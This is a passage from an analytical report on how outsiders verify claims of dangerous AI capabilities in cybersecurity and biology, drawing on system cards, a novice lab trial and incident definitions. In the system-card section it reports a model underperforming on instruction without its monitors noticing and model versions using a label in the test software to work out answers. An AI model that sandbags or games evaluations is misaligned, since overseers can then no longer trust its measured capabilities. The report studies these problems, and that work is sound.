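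AISLE's second experiment is better evidence. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes a simple scanner that goes through every file separately, so nobody has to select the function. Six models, given three attempts each at the file with the FreeBSD flaw, found it in 13 of 18 runs and correctly ignored the repaired version in 17 of 18. Fort also scanned about 35,000 files of FreeBSD code, and its maintainers confirmed at least one new flaw. But the scan left hundreds of possible flaws, and he had to sort them and review the top 30 to 40 with help from other AI tools. He gave no results for the subtler OpenBSD flaw.

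In clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested*, an independent test of the scanner, two open-weight models at first appeared to miss the FreeBSD flaw, but a second run gave a different result. If a model finds a flaw two times in three, a single run will miss it a third of the time. One failed attempt to replicate a discovery is therefore weak evidence against it.

Together, these results support a weaker version of AISLE's claim, that cheap models can find some of the same flaws if a scaffold divides up the code and something filters out false alarms. They don't show that cheap models can match Mythos Preview at exploiting flaws, where Epoch AI found the clearest improvement.

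### More searching or a better searcher

It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws than older models. Across 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and Epoch AI points out that older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. A fair comparison would give an older model the same code and budget.

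Outsiders couldn't make that comparison for most of the discoveries. Anthropic reported that over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unfixed, and it withheld the details because publishing them would have been irresponsible. Outsiders could therefore examine only the small sample that Anthropic had chosen to describe.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Measuring uplift requires human participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in biology. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to a group that could use the internet but no language models, and 77 to a group that could use both the internet and the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI,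 without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests.

For eight weeks, the participants spent four hours a day, five days a week, in a working laboratory. The staff told them what to achieve but not how, and the list of available materials included some useless ones. Three of the five tasks made up the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. These resemble the main steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the participants worked with a type not known to cause disease.

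The design addresses several problems that spoiled other claims. The researchers blocked email and messaging apps so nobody could ask an expert for help. Two coordinators mixed the samples from both groups, and the staff who graded them didn't know whose they were. The researchers registered their main question before the trial began. Four people in the internet group later admitted to occasionally using AI tools, but leaving them out didn't change any conclusions.

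Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Too few people succeeded in either group for the trial to establish that the models were useless. The researchers had planned the trial assuming success rates of about 19% with the internet and 40% with models. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

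The other results suggest a modest benefit. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. Those with models also finished that task about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

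After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that a novice with access to language models would be about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as a novice with the internet alone, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices could do such a task with the internet alone, the central estimate implies that about 28% could do it with a language model, with an interval from 15% to 52%. The trial is therefore consistent with anything from a slight handicap to a large benefit, but it counts against a fivefold or tenfold uplift on tasks like these.

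Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% and 27% for the core sequence. The result surprised many of them, but the ratio between their two predictions, 2.25, is within the interval for a typical task. Their clearest mistake was underestimating how hard the work is for any novice. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that their estimates of biological risk converged after they saw the results and one another's forecasts.

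### Why high test scores and the trial can both be right

Another study from the same month seems to contradict the trial. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert results were available.

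Zhang's participants used several of the same models as Hong's, so better models don't explain the difference. Zhang's study had only 57 participants, and just ten of them worked on the written and multiple-choice questions. A few participants also came across some of the questions online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on one test early. But the effect is large enough that these problems probably don't account for most of it.

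Participants in Zhang's study only had to find the right answer, while those in the laboratory trial also had to keep cells alive for weeks. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone.

Bad advice was another obstacle. In the DNA assembly task, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, one of the researchers, as saying that models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The experts who write test questions describe a problem precisely and in technical language, but a novice may not know which details to mention and may not recognize a wrong answer.

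Novices also didn't use the models as well as they could have. Zhang and colleagues found that a model working alone often scored higher than a novice using one. In the laboratory trial, 40% of those with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph could have helped diagnose a failed experiment. But people who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells, so heavier use alone wouldn't have solved the problem.

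A developer that cites a high score on the Virology Capabilities Test as proof of uplift therefore goes beyond the evidence, as does a critic who cites the trial as proof of safety.

### What the trial leaves open about newer models

The trial ended in August 2025, and no comparable one with 2026 models seems to have appeared. The best available evidence comes from *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, in which Rodriguez, Mak and Admans analyzed the participants' conversations. They found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice and that 2026 models were more accurate. A repeat of the trial with newer models might find a much larger benefit if bad advice was the main obstacle, but better advice will help less if the participants mainly lacked manual skill.

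Manual skill may not be such a strong barrier. More than half of the novices grew cells with only the internet to help them, although the researchers had expected this to be difficult without a teacher. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest routes to biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills. However, very few people in the same trial completed the whole core sequence, which suggests that the barrier is strong.

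The trial didn't test trained biologists, whom a model might help in other ways, or people using specialized software built around a model. It also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

### How a claim reaches someone who can test it

An outside finder usually has good reason to go to the developer first, because the developer knows exactly which version was running and has unpublished test records. But the developer may have a commercial interest in finding that nothing is wrong. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and others, proposes borrowing the arrangements already used for software flaws. Finders would fill in a standard report, and developers would run disclosure programs that protect researchers who act in good faith. A shared system would pass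 reports to everyone they might affect, including other developers. Sharing matters for capability findings because a scaffold that brings out a dangerous ability in one model may well work on competing models.

The protection matters because serious testing may require getting around safeguards or requesting dangerous material, which terms of use often forbid. A company can close the tester's account, which also ends the research. In the United States, researchers may also worry about laws against unauthorized access to computers, even if nobody has threatened to sue them. People with a university or employer behind them can take these risks more easily than an ordinary user who discovers something by accident.

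A bill before the US Congress would create a public channel for such reports. Deborah Ross and two other members of the House of Representatives introduced the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, H.R. 9333, in June 2026. The revised text, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, support voluntary reporting and set up a national database of AI flaws. NIST would also work with companies, universities and others on common definitions and on rules for when to publish.

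The revised text defines a flaw as conditions or behaviors that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The definition doesn't require that harm has occurred. A jailbreak fits it, but a capability finding may not. If a model turns out to be better at hacking than its developer reported, it isn't obvious which policy that violates, unless the developer had promised not to release a model with that ability. The reference to implicit policies might be broad enough to cover such a finding, and the definitions that NIST would develop could settle the question.

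The bill gives researchers no legal protection and doesn't require anyone to test a report. A database could therefore fill up with claims like AISLE's first one without anyone finding out how much help the models had.

Few organizations can do that testing for every kind of claim. Anyone with suitable computers can rerun an experiment on an open-weight model, as clearbluejar did. For a closed model, an outsider depends on the company for access and may find that the version has changed or that a safeguard now blocks the request. Mythos Preview was available only to selected organizations. The UK government's AI Security Institute had access, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* confirms that the model was a step up from earlier ones. The evaluation is more informative than the arguments between vendors because the institute could run the model itself and wasn't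 selling a rival product.

Checking a biological claim requires a laboratory as well as access to the model. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the UK has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, partly to make sure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. The lab has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. It could become a natural place to check outsiders' findings, although OpenAI and Anthropic are paying for much of it and it would have to test their models.

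### Waiting for proof or reporting early

A rigorous trial takes too long to serve as a warning about the model it tests. In a post for METR (2026), one of the people who ran the laboratory trial reports that it cost $1.9 million and took a team of four over a year. Four new leading models came out during the trial, and the results appeared six months after it ended. The post recommends running such trials about twice a year to check whether quicker tests are reliable. It also argues that companies should start building safeguards before a trial proves they are needed, because safeguards can take months to build.

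This plan accepts some extra risk between trials. METR considers that tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the developer can tighten a model's safeguards later, but not if a release is irreversible. The case for an early report is therefore strongest before a company publishes a model's weights.

Early reports also do damage when they are wrong. Fort added the test on repaired code to his post within two days of Anthropic's announcement, and readers could check his work because he had published the models' full responses. Even a correction that quick probably never reached many of the people who saw the headlines. Mistakes by governments can do more harm. The US order that led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 followed a report of results that, according to Anthropic, weaker models could match. Trying the same prompts on an older model first would have taken little effort.

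The amount of proof required should depend on what action a report would lead to. A single success can justify a confidential warning to a developer or an agency, if the finder labels the result as preliminary and states the model version, the scaffold, the number of attempts and any human help. Suspending a model because of a new ability should normally wait until older models have been tested for comparison and someone with no stake in the outcome has repeated the result. A trial with human participants can come later still, and will mainly help in judging the next report.

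## Developers' pre-release documents as the record of what was expected

A verified capability finding is unexpected only if it exceeds the baseline in the developer's pre-release documents. A usable baseline identifies the model version, scaffold and computing budget tested, and gives the number of attempts and successes on each task. It also lists the abilities the developer believes it has ruled out, with the evidence, and includes a forecast of how much the model might improve within a stated period through better prompts, tools or fine-tuning.

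The number of attempts matters because a model's average success rate can obscure tasks it completes only occasionally. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's model had an average success rate of 59% on ten long cyber exercises, but it succeeded at least once on nine of them. A reader who saw only the average might think the model could not do several of the exercises.

It can also be unclear which configuration was tested. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) also covers GPT-5.5 Pro, a setting that runs the same underlying model with more parallel computing. OpenAI generally treated the ordinary version's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro and tested Pro separately only where it thought the setting could materially change the risk. This saves a lot of testing, but if a Pro user succeeds at a task that only the ordinary version had attempted, it is hard to say whether the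 result goes beyond the baseline.

### What OpenAI recorded about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains much of the information needed for a baseline. In one assessment, experts asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They gave it source code, standard research tools, web access, OpenAI's Codex scaffold at its highest effort setting and up to 64 helper agents. The experts supervised for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts realized that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra adapted its attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It broke the operating system's protections in less than 12 hours.

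An outsider with similar resources could compare a later result with these successes, but individual successes don't show how often Astra would succeed.

The same card reports Irregular's tests of the model, which give a different impression. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven most difficult challenges. Irregular tested without access to the public internet, which may partly explain why its results differ from OpenAI's. If a university later used Astra to break into one of Irregular's hardened targets, the result would exceed Irregular's findings but not OpenAI's.

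OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. Critical is the higher of the framework's two levels, above High, so almost any later discovery about Astra's hacking skills would be consistent with the rating. Only the individual test results could show that a discovery was unexpected.

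Some of those results can't help either, because Astra's scores are already perfect or nearly so. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser, it scored 100% even at the lowest effort tested. OpenAI suspects that the score is inflated, and an inflated score can make a genuine discovery after release look expected. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw from memory and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended.

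The biology results are more useful because they include abilities that OpenAI thinks Astra lacks. OpenAI's Critical level in biology covers helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole process without human help. OpenAI uses four tests of biological prediction as indicators, and Astra fell short of the threshold on all of them. Each score below is the better of OpenAI's results for Astra and for a version trained not to refuse, where OpenAI tested one.

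| What the model had to predict | Best score | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| How well altered virus shells package, a problem in gene therapy | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How mutations affect a well-studied human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which bat coronaviruses enter which mammals' cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| How viruses and their bacterial hosts evolve (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

A later score above one of these thresholds would be good evidence of an unexpected ability, although OpenAI describes the thresholds as preliminary. Outsiders can't easily repeat the three newest tests, because they use unpublished laboratory data. Keeping the data private prevents models from learning the answers during training, but it also means a university would usually have to run a similar test and argue that the results are comparable.

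Refusals make the biology scores harder to interpret. Astra scored 63% on 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge. When OpenAI counted every refusal and incomplete safe answer as correct, the score rose to 90%, above the experts' 80%. If someone removed Astra's refusals and it scored 85%, that would be higher than the original 63% but still below the adjusted 90%. Publishing both scores is helpful because the adjusted score is the highest Astra could reach by ending refusals alone.

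### Anthropic's comparisons with earlier models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 relies heavily on comparisons in its summary. Anthropic treats the model as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons, but not new ones. It reports that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 in tests of these abilities, and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 from being treated as able to help make new weapons. In cybersecurity, Opus 5.5 matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every reported test, but Anthropic saw "no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities".

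That statement is specific enough that a researcher could later contradict it by showing Opus 5.5 inventing a new kind of attack. But it is weaker than a claim to have ruled out the ability, and its value depends on how hard Anthropic looked for that ability.

An outsider can easily check a comparison with an earlier model if both models are available, by giving them the same task with the same scaffold. But any mistake in the earlier assessment carries over to the new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published three weeks before the one for Opus 5.5, expressed some uncertainty about its conclusion that the model fell below the higher weapons level. If that conclusion was wrong, the judgment about Opus 5.5 is probably wrong too.

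In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described the model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi thought it made sense to use earlier models' results to decide which thresholds Opus 5 had passed. He was less happy with the autonomy tests, which had become so easy for the models that they no longer distinguished between them, leaving Anthropic to rely on its impressions.

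### Zero successes in ten runs

Suppose a company reports that its model failed a cyber exercise in all ten runs. Five months later, university researchers build a new scaffold, and the same model succeeds in four runs out of ten. Whether the later result is unexpected depends on what the company claimed and on how much ten failures can establish.

If the model's true success rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance that it fails all $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still compatible with no successes, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

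$$p_{\text{max}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For ten runs, the limit is about 26%, so a model that succeeds a quarter of the time could have produced the company's result by chance. A model with a 5% success rate would fail all ten runs about 60% of the time. An attacker may need only one success, and one who ran that same model 100 times would have a better than 99% chance of getting it.

The results are reasonable but not overwhelming evidence that the university's scaffold helped. If it had no effect, the chance that all four successes in the combined 20 runs would fall in the university's 10 is about 4%. The university could strengthen the evidence by running the company's original scaffold again alongside the new one.

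If the company's card gives only the measured score, it is more sensible to call the university's result unexpected when it is higher than the company's runs allow than when it is merely above zero. Even a model with a 5% success rate will succeed sooner or later. Four successes in ten isn't clearly higher than the company's runs allow, because a model with a 26% success rate, the upper limit from those runs, gets at least four in ten about a quarter of the time. If the company had run the exercise 100 times without success, the limit would have been about 3%, and four successes in ten would have been extremely unlikely without a real change.

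If a company's model card states that the model cannot complete an exercise, one verified success by a university disproves the claim. The company's ten runs never justified that claim. If the card instead limits the claim to the scaffold and budget the company tested, the university's result is compatible with it and shows only that another scaffold works better.

A forecast would be more informative. Suppose the company predicted that new scaffolds would raise the success rate to no more than 20% within six months. If the true rate were 20%, the university would still get four or more successes in ten runs about 12% of the time, so its result casts doubt on the forecast but doesn't refute it. Eight successes in 20 runs would be stronger evidence, because a result at least that high would occur only about 3% of the time. If the company had predicted a rate of 50%, the university's result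 would be expected, even though nobody had seen the model succeed before.

OpenAI's record for Astra includes a real example of such a zero. In one test, a model had to choose which of five similar proteins would bind to a target, without being told that only one would. Astra scored 0.0%, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. A later score of 7% from Astra would exceed its official result but show no more ability than Sol had already shown. OpenAI is retiring the test, partly because some intermediate versions of the model used a label in the test software to work out how many proteins would bind.

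A model can also score zero because it isn't trying. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to underperform in tests, could do so without its monitors noticing. This makes a low score less reassuring, although it doesn't show that Astra would underperform without being told to. More runs wouldn't help, because the model could underperform in all of them.

Companies could often afford more runs. AISI's long cyber runs cost about $10 each on average, so 90 more at that price would cost about $900 per exercise. The total would be large for a company with hundreds of exercises, but it could reserve the extra runs for the few abilities it most wants to rule out.

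### How drug safety defines "unexpected"

Drug companies also have to decide what counts as unexpected. In US drug trials, the company sets out what it knows about the drug in a reference document called the investigator's brochure. A reaction is unexpected if the brochure does not list it, or lists it only in a milder or less specific form. For example, liver failure is unexpected if the brochure lists only mild changes in liver function. International guidance uses much the same test.

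The US rules also treat a reaction as unexpected if the brochure mentions it only as something that happens with similar drugs, without connecting it to the particular drug. AI developers' warnings are even broader. The Astra card, for example, largely repeats OpenAI's warning for o3 that other prompts, fine-tuning or scaffolds could bring out behavior its tests had missed. Under a similar rule, this warning wouldn't make every later discovery expected.

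The distinction between levels of severity also applies here. A card reporting that a model succeeded at student hacking exercises does not give readers reason to expect that it can take over a company's network, although both are cyber abilities.

The comparison works less well for the reference document itself. Many patients take the same drug in known doses, so a reaction's absence from the brochure is some evidence that it is rare. A general-purpose model can do far more things than anyone has tested, so an ability may be absent from a card because nobody looked for it. Drug trials can miss rare reactions too, but an AI tester may miss even a common ability by not thinking of the task.

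A model also changes in use more than a drug does. Patients may take a drug with other medicines or at the wrong dose, but a model can become more capable when someone writes better software for it. The closest equivalent to a drug's dose is the model's scaffold and computing budget, and a developer can't test every combination or anticipate tools that don't exist yet.

AI abilities have no shared scale of severity either. Doctors can broadly agree that liver failure is worse than a mild change in a blood test, but it is much harder to say whether a model that solves 40% of one company's cyber exercises is more dangerous than one that solves 70% of another's. Developers also have considerable freedom over what to include in a system card, although some laws now set minimum requirements.

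A hacking ability that a developer predicted can still endanger a hospital, just as a drug reaction that a company expected can still hurt the patient. Whether a finding is unexpected is therefore a poor way to decide who needs a warning, though it is useful for judging the developer's tests.

### Why a developer might prefer a vague card

If companies had to report only unexpected capabilities, they could most easily avoid reports by writing down few expectations or by describing every ability as possible. Outsiders could prove a developer wrong on any of ten precise predictions it published, but they couldn't do the same to a competitor that described its model's risks as "acceptable."

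A cautious statement can be impossible for later findings to contradict, even when the developer has no bad intention. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. OpenAI had reached that conclusion only the night before, and the announcement gave the public useful notice before the model came out. But if OpenAI had published nothing more, no later finding about Astra's hacking skills could have contradicted the announcement. In September, OpenAI released the card with detailed test results and concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level.

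OpenAI's High rating for Astra in biology is also precautionary. Astra scored above OpenAI's thresholds on three of four tests of laboratory knowledge, after the company adjusted one score for refusals, but OpenAI adds that laboratory trials with people might eventually change its conclusion. If such a trial showed that Astra gives novices substantial help, the result would be important new evidence, though it would be consistent with the rating, because OpenAI had already assumed this level of ability.

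A company that assigned high ratings merely to avoid reports would lose customers and spend more on protection, which limits the temptation to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published two days before the release, announced that only a group of testers would initially have access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI also had to strengthen its safeguards. Vague wording is a less expensive way to avoid a precise claim, because it doesn't trigger those restrictions.

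Some developers describe tests without giving enough results for comparison. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi complained that Google had done this in its report on Gemini 3 Pro and that Anthropic sometimes did too. Developers can have legitimate reasons to withhold details, especially those that would help someone attack a system or make a weapon. But a success rate is usually less dangerous than an account of how the model succeeded, so the need to keep the method secret doesn't automatically justify withholding the score.

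Without a card, outsiders have nothing to compare their results with. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March, some weeks before publishing its card. An outsider who discovered something dangerous in those weeks could have used an older model's card, but only by assuming that the new model was no more capable. A card published after release is also harder to use as a record of what was expected, because its authors may already know what users have found.

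### Treating undocumented abilities as unexpected

A simple way to discourage vague cards would be to treat an ability as unexpected unless the developer had specifically recorded or predicted it. A company could no longer avoid a report by leaving out a test, and if it published no card, every relevant finding would count as unexpected. A broad warning about future scaffolds would not count as a prediction.

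The rule would need limits, because users constantly discover harmless undocumented abilities, such as skill at crossword puzzles, that authorities would not need to know about. It could apply only to agreed dangerous subjects and to results above some level of severity. Even then it would miss dangers outside those subjects, such as o3's ability to work out where someone took a photograph.

Treating pre-release documents as the record of what was expected could encourage developers to list everything they can imagine. A company might predict that its model could break into any system, given suitable tools, and then claim to have expected every success. One way to prevent this is to count a prediction only if it names the task, the conditions and a likely success rate. OpenAI's biology thresholds come fairly close to this standard, but its warning that other scaffolds could bring out more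 capabilities does not.

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the European Union's code of practice asks developers to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. A later finding that the model has reached that tier would then contradict the developer's pre-release record. Such a tier would be especially useful for models like Astra that have already reached the top level in a company's own framework.

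Developers may still have good reasons not to publish the details. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that they share test results from before and after release with governments, other developers and independent experts. They would also share the underlying code and data, so experts could repeat unpublished tests. Developers would receive information from others only if they contributed their own. This could encourage them to provide better records, though the incentive is weakest for a company far ahead of its competitors, which has little to learn from them.

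### Safety margins and repeated tests

A developer can also allow for abilities it hasn't seen by adding a safety margin, such as the buffer Davidson and colleagues recommend. If its strict safeguards already applied at a 10% success rate, a new scaffold that raised the rate to 40% would be less alarming.

The margin has to allow for both bad luck in the original test and later improvements in tools. In the example of the ten failed runs, the company could allow for bad luck by treating the model as if its success rate were 26%. That figure doesn't account for scaffolds that don't exist yet, so the company would still have to guess how much to add for them. More runs would reduce only the allowance for bad luck.

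Margins also inconvenience legitimate users. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 what it called a temporarily wider margin against jailbreaks while it worked to reduce the number of harmless requests its filters block by mistake. That margin applies to the safeguards and not to the measurement of the model's abilities, but a company that adopts strict protections before it needs them will cause similar problems.

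A wide safety margin can make reporting worse if a company publishes only the cautious capability level it uses for safeguards and omits the score it measured. When a company already treats its model as having reached a dangerous level, a later discovery that it has done so may look unremarkable. The company should therefore publish both the measured score and the cautious level, so that outsiders could see that the safeguards had allowed for the new ability even though the test had missed it.

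Repeating the tests would reduce the need to guess about new tools. Anthropic's first safety policy, from September 2023, called for tests every three months to check for improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed to test for every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's October 2024 revision changed its interval to six months' worth of progress in fine-tuning and other ways of bringing out a model's abilities. According to METR's comparison, nine of twelve companies' policies covered the timing or frequency of tests by December 2025, and seven covered efforts to bring out a model's full abilities.

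In the university example, a test after three months might have found the new ability two months before the university did, provided that a similar scaffold already existed. If the university had invented the scaffold in the fifth month, the test would have missed the ability. Developers could therefore combine regular tests with extra ones after an important new tool appears. On September 29, OpenAI added an appendix to the Astra card about dots, a new kind of always-on agent that uses the model. A developer has an obvious occasion to update its record when it releases a new product, but it may never hear about a scaffold built by someone else.

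Repeated tests are only useful if the results remain comparable. OpenAI has stopped using two of its older cyber tests because they are too easy for newer models, and it slightly changed how it scores ExploitBench. It also cautions that its reported results for older models may come from later versions of those models. These changes make sense when a company is measuring its newest model. But to find out whether new tools have made an older model more dangerous, the company needs to keep the old test and the original version of the model, and change only the tools.

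A developer that updates a model's card also needs to preserve the earlier version. Otherwise the developer could discover a dangerous ability in a repeated test, add it to the card and then argue that an outsider who reports the same ability has found nothing unexpected. The developer's own discovery should count as a capability finding if it goes beyond what the earlier version reported. OpenAI's dated list of changes to the Astra card helps, but readers also need access to the earlier text and scores.

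## Whether a capability is a condition or an event in incident definitions

Even a finding that clearly exceeds a developer's baseline may not count as an incident, because an incident happens on a particular date, while a capability is a lasting property of a model. If a researcher gets a model to break into a practice network on a Tuesday, the model could probably have done it on Monday and will still be able to do it on Wednesday. Definitions of AI incidents handle this mismatch differently, so the choice of definition can determine whether a duty to report incidents covers the researcher's discovery.

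### The OECD's definitions

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, has tried to write definitions that governments can share. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which "the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads, "directly or indirectly", to any of these harms:

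- "injury or harm to the health of a person or groups of people"
- "disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure"
- "violations of human rights", or "a breach of obligations under the applicable law" where these are "intended to protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights"
- "harm to property, communities or the environment"

The definition of an AI hazard begins with the same words, but requires only that the development, use or malfunction "could plausibly lead to an AI incident", meaning any of the same four harms.

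A capability finding isn't an AI incident under these definitions because it hasn't led to harm, but it could still be a hazard. It meets the "development, use or malfunction" condition even if the model hasn't malfunctioned, since the developer's training produced the ability and the researcher used the model to demonstrate it.

A capability is a lasting state of affairs rather than an event, so it fits the ordinary meaning of "circumstance". Perset and Aranda's notes mostly support this reading. The two count AI-related risks as hazards if the risks could lead to incidents, and they accept that a hazard can exist at any stage of a system's life. Another note is ambiguous because it describes hazards as "not simply AI models in general" but also parts of how people design, train and operate a system. This could mean that a model and its surroundings can both be hazards, or that a model isn't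 a hazard merely because it exists. On either reading, a particular model with a demonstrated ability, together with the scaffold that brings it out, would be a strong candidate for a hazard.

A narrower reading also has some support. The paper's summary calls a hazard "an event", as does the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, an article introducing the definitions. Perset and Aranda explain the longer phrase as a way to cover small hazards that add up to a serious one, rather than standing abilities.

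The last phrase, "could plausibly lead", sets no minimum probability or time limit, and it doesn't require the model to give anyone uplift or the danger to be new. By this definition, GPT-6 Astra was arguably a hazard on the day OpenAI released it with a Critical rating, and a later discovery about its hacking skills wouldn't change its status. The definition therefore covers capability findings only by also covering dangerous abilities that are already known. The OECD's narrower category, the serious AI hazard, covers dangers such as death or irreversible disruption of infrastructure, but it doesn't require anything new either. A government that wanted to hear about discoveries would have to add a requirement that the danger be new, which the OECD allows.

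### How the OECD's monitor applies them

The OECD also runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models from OpenAI sort clusters of news articles into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. If the labels on the articles in a cluster differ, the cluster gets the most common one.

In April 2026, the monitor recorded Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview. The OECD's *Anthropic Restricts Release of Claude Mythos AI Over Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) labels it a hazard, on the grounds that the model could plausibly lead to cyberattacks but had not yet caused any harm. Of the 21 articles in the entry, 14 are labelled hazards, 2 incidents and 5 background information. One of the two incident labels is based on counting the software flaws that Mythos Preview had found as harm that had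 already happened.

These labels are weak evidence of what the definitions mean, because AI models generate them and the OECD doesn't endorse them. Anthropic also announced the ability itself, so it wasn't a discovery after release. The monitor's entry on the Virology Capabilities Test, *AI Outperforms Virologists, Raising Bioweapon Concerns* (2025), is a closer case because the models in that study were already public. The monitor evidently includes some capability findings, at least when the press covers them.

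But the monitor is poorly suited to counting them. Articles published more than four days after the first ones are likely to become a separate entry, so one capability that stays in the news can look like several hazards. Mythos has at least two more entries, *Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Raises Global Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) from April 17 and *Anthropic's Mythos AI Uncovers Massive Security Flaws, Triggers Global Cybersecurity Response* (2026) from May 23.

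The OECD has also designed a form for people to report incidents and hazards directly. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists 29 fields, seven of them mandatory. A researcher could use the form to report a capability, because "hazard" is one of the options for severity and the date of first occurrence is optional. But the form has no field for what the developer had reported before release, and the scaffold and number of attempts would have to go in an optional box for steps to reproduce the incident. A complete form could therefore still leave an authority unable to tell whether the finding was unexpected.

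### Definitions that require an event

Wei and Heim define an incident by its effects, as an event that caused harm or could have caused it, though they don't claim that this wording is ready for use in a law. They separate incidents from issues, which are conditions of a system. An issue starts as a hazard within the system and becomes a "situation" once the system is exposed to the outside world. A released model's ability to attack networks fits this description well. The researcher's break-in was an event but not a near miss, and the capability it revealed is an issue.

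The AI Incident Database, a public collection that volunteers and researchers contribute to, draws a similar line. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to look first for a specific event. Near harm counts, but only if something independent of the system prevented the damage. A robot that moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power would count as near harm, but one that detects the fault and shuts itself down usually wouldn't. By default, editors exclude demonstrations of an attack that caused no harm or near harm outside the test, though they can still keep a report about one as an issue.

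The database added this second category because its original rules excluded useful reports. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* describes a backlog of reports that didn't qualify as incidents but still helped people understand where AI might cause harm. One example on the AI Incident Database's website is a news story about how small changes to street signs could fool image-recognition software. It didn't qualify because nobody had yet exploited the weakness.

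The table applies the three sets of definitions to the same cases.

| Case | Perset and Aranda | Wei and Heim | Atherton and McGregor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model breaks into an isolated practice network | Hazard, if "circumstance" includes abilities | Issue | Issue |
| An agent escapes from a test, and an outsider stops it before it does any damage | Hazard | Incident | Incident |
| A criminal uses a model to lock a hospital's records | Incident | Incident | Incident |

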